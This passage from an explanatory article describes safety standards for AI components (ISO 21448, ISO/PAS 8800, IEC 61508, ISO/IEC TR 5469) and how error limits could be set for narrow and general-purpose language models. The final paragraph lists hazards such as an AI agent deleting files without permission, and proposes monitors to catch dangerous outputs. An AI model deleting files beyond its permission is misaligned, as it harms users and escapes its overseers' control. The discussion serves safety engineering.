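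Automotive standards provide more explicitly for error limits. ISO 21448, a full standard since 2022, requires quantitative acceptance criteria and validation targets, according to Burton. The manufacturer has to justify the numbers. Developers first verify the system in known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the car is to encounter them. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and update its requirements. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks. ISO 26262 still covers hardware and software faults, largely through process requirements.

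ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both car standards to AI. It covers safety requirements for AI, the data, verification and validation, and the assurance argument. As a publicly available specification, it has a lower status than a full international standard. AMLAS contributed to its development, and under both, a test result needs an argument explaining why it is sufficient.

Outside these industries, IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for whole safety functions, but engineers traditionally count only random hardware faults towards them. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, describes suitable methods but sets no requirements. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add them. None of these documents gives an acceptable error rate for a neural network, so that number still has to come from the hazard analysis.

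### General-purpose models

Paterson and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for conventional components such as image classifiers, not for large language models. The method can still apply when a language model has one fixed job. For example, if an airline uses one to sort maintenance reports into urgent and routine, engineers can describe the reports it will receive, give each missed urgent report a cost of 1, and derive a limit from the harm that a delay would cause. The model's other abilities do not affect this calculation as long as the software accepts only those two answers. In 2026, Lamb and colleagues trained models to judge whether text is safe. That task is similarly narrow, so an ordinary error bound is possible for those models.

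A general assistant has no such single task, and an invented number that may be harmless in a story may be dangerous in an answer about a medicine. Developers could average the costs over all requests, but they would have to put very different harms on one scale and know how often each kind of request occurs, which changes as users find new uses. A limit on the average would also hardly constrain errors on rare but dangerous requests, such as questions about doses.

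Developers can write a separate requirement, with its own evaluation cost, for each known hazard, such as a wrong dose or the deletion of files without permission. They can also require a monitor to catch a stated share of dangerous outputs, and test that monitor as a classifier. If the model acts over many steps, each action changes its later inputs, so the tests have to score whole tasks instead of single answers. A safety case for the assistant as a whole would also need an argument that the list of hazards is complete enough, which measured error rates for the listed hazards cannot support.
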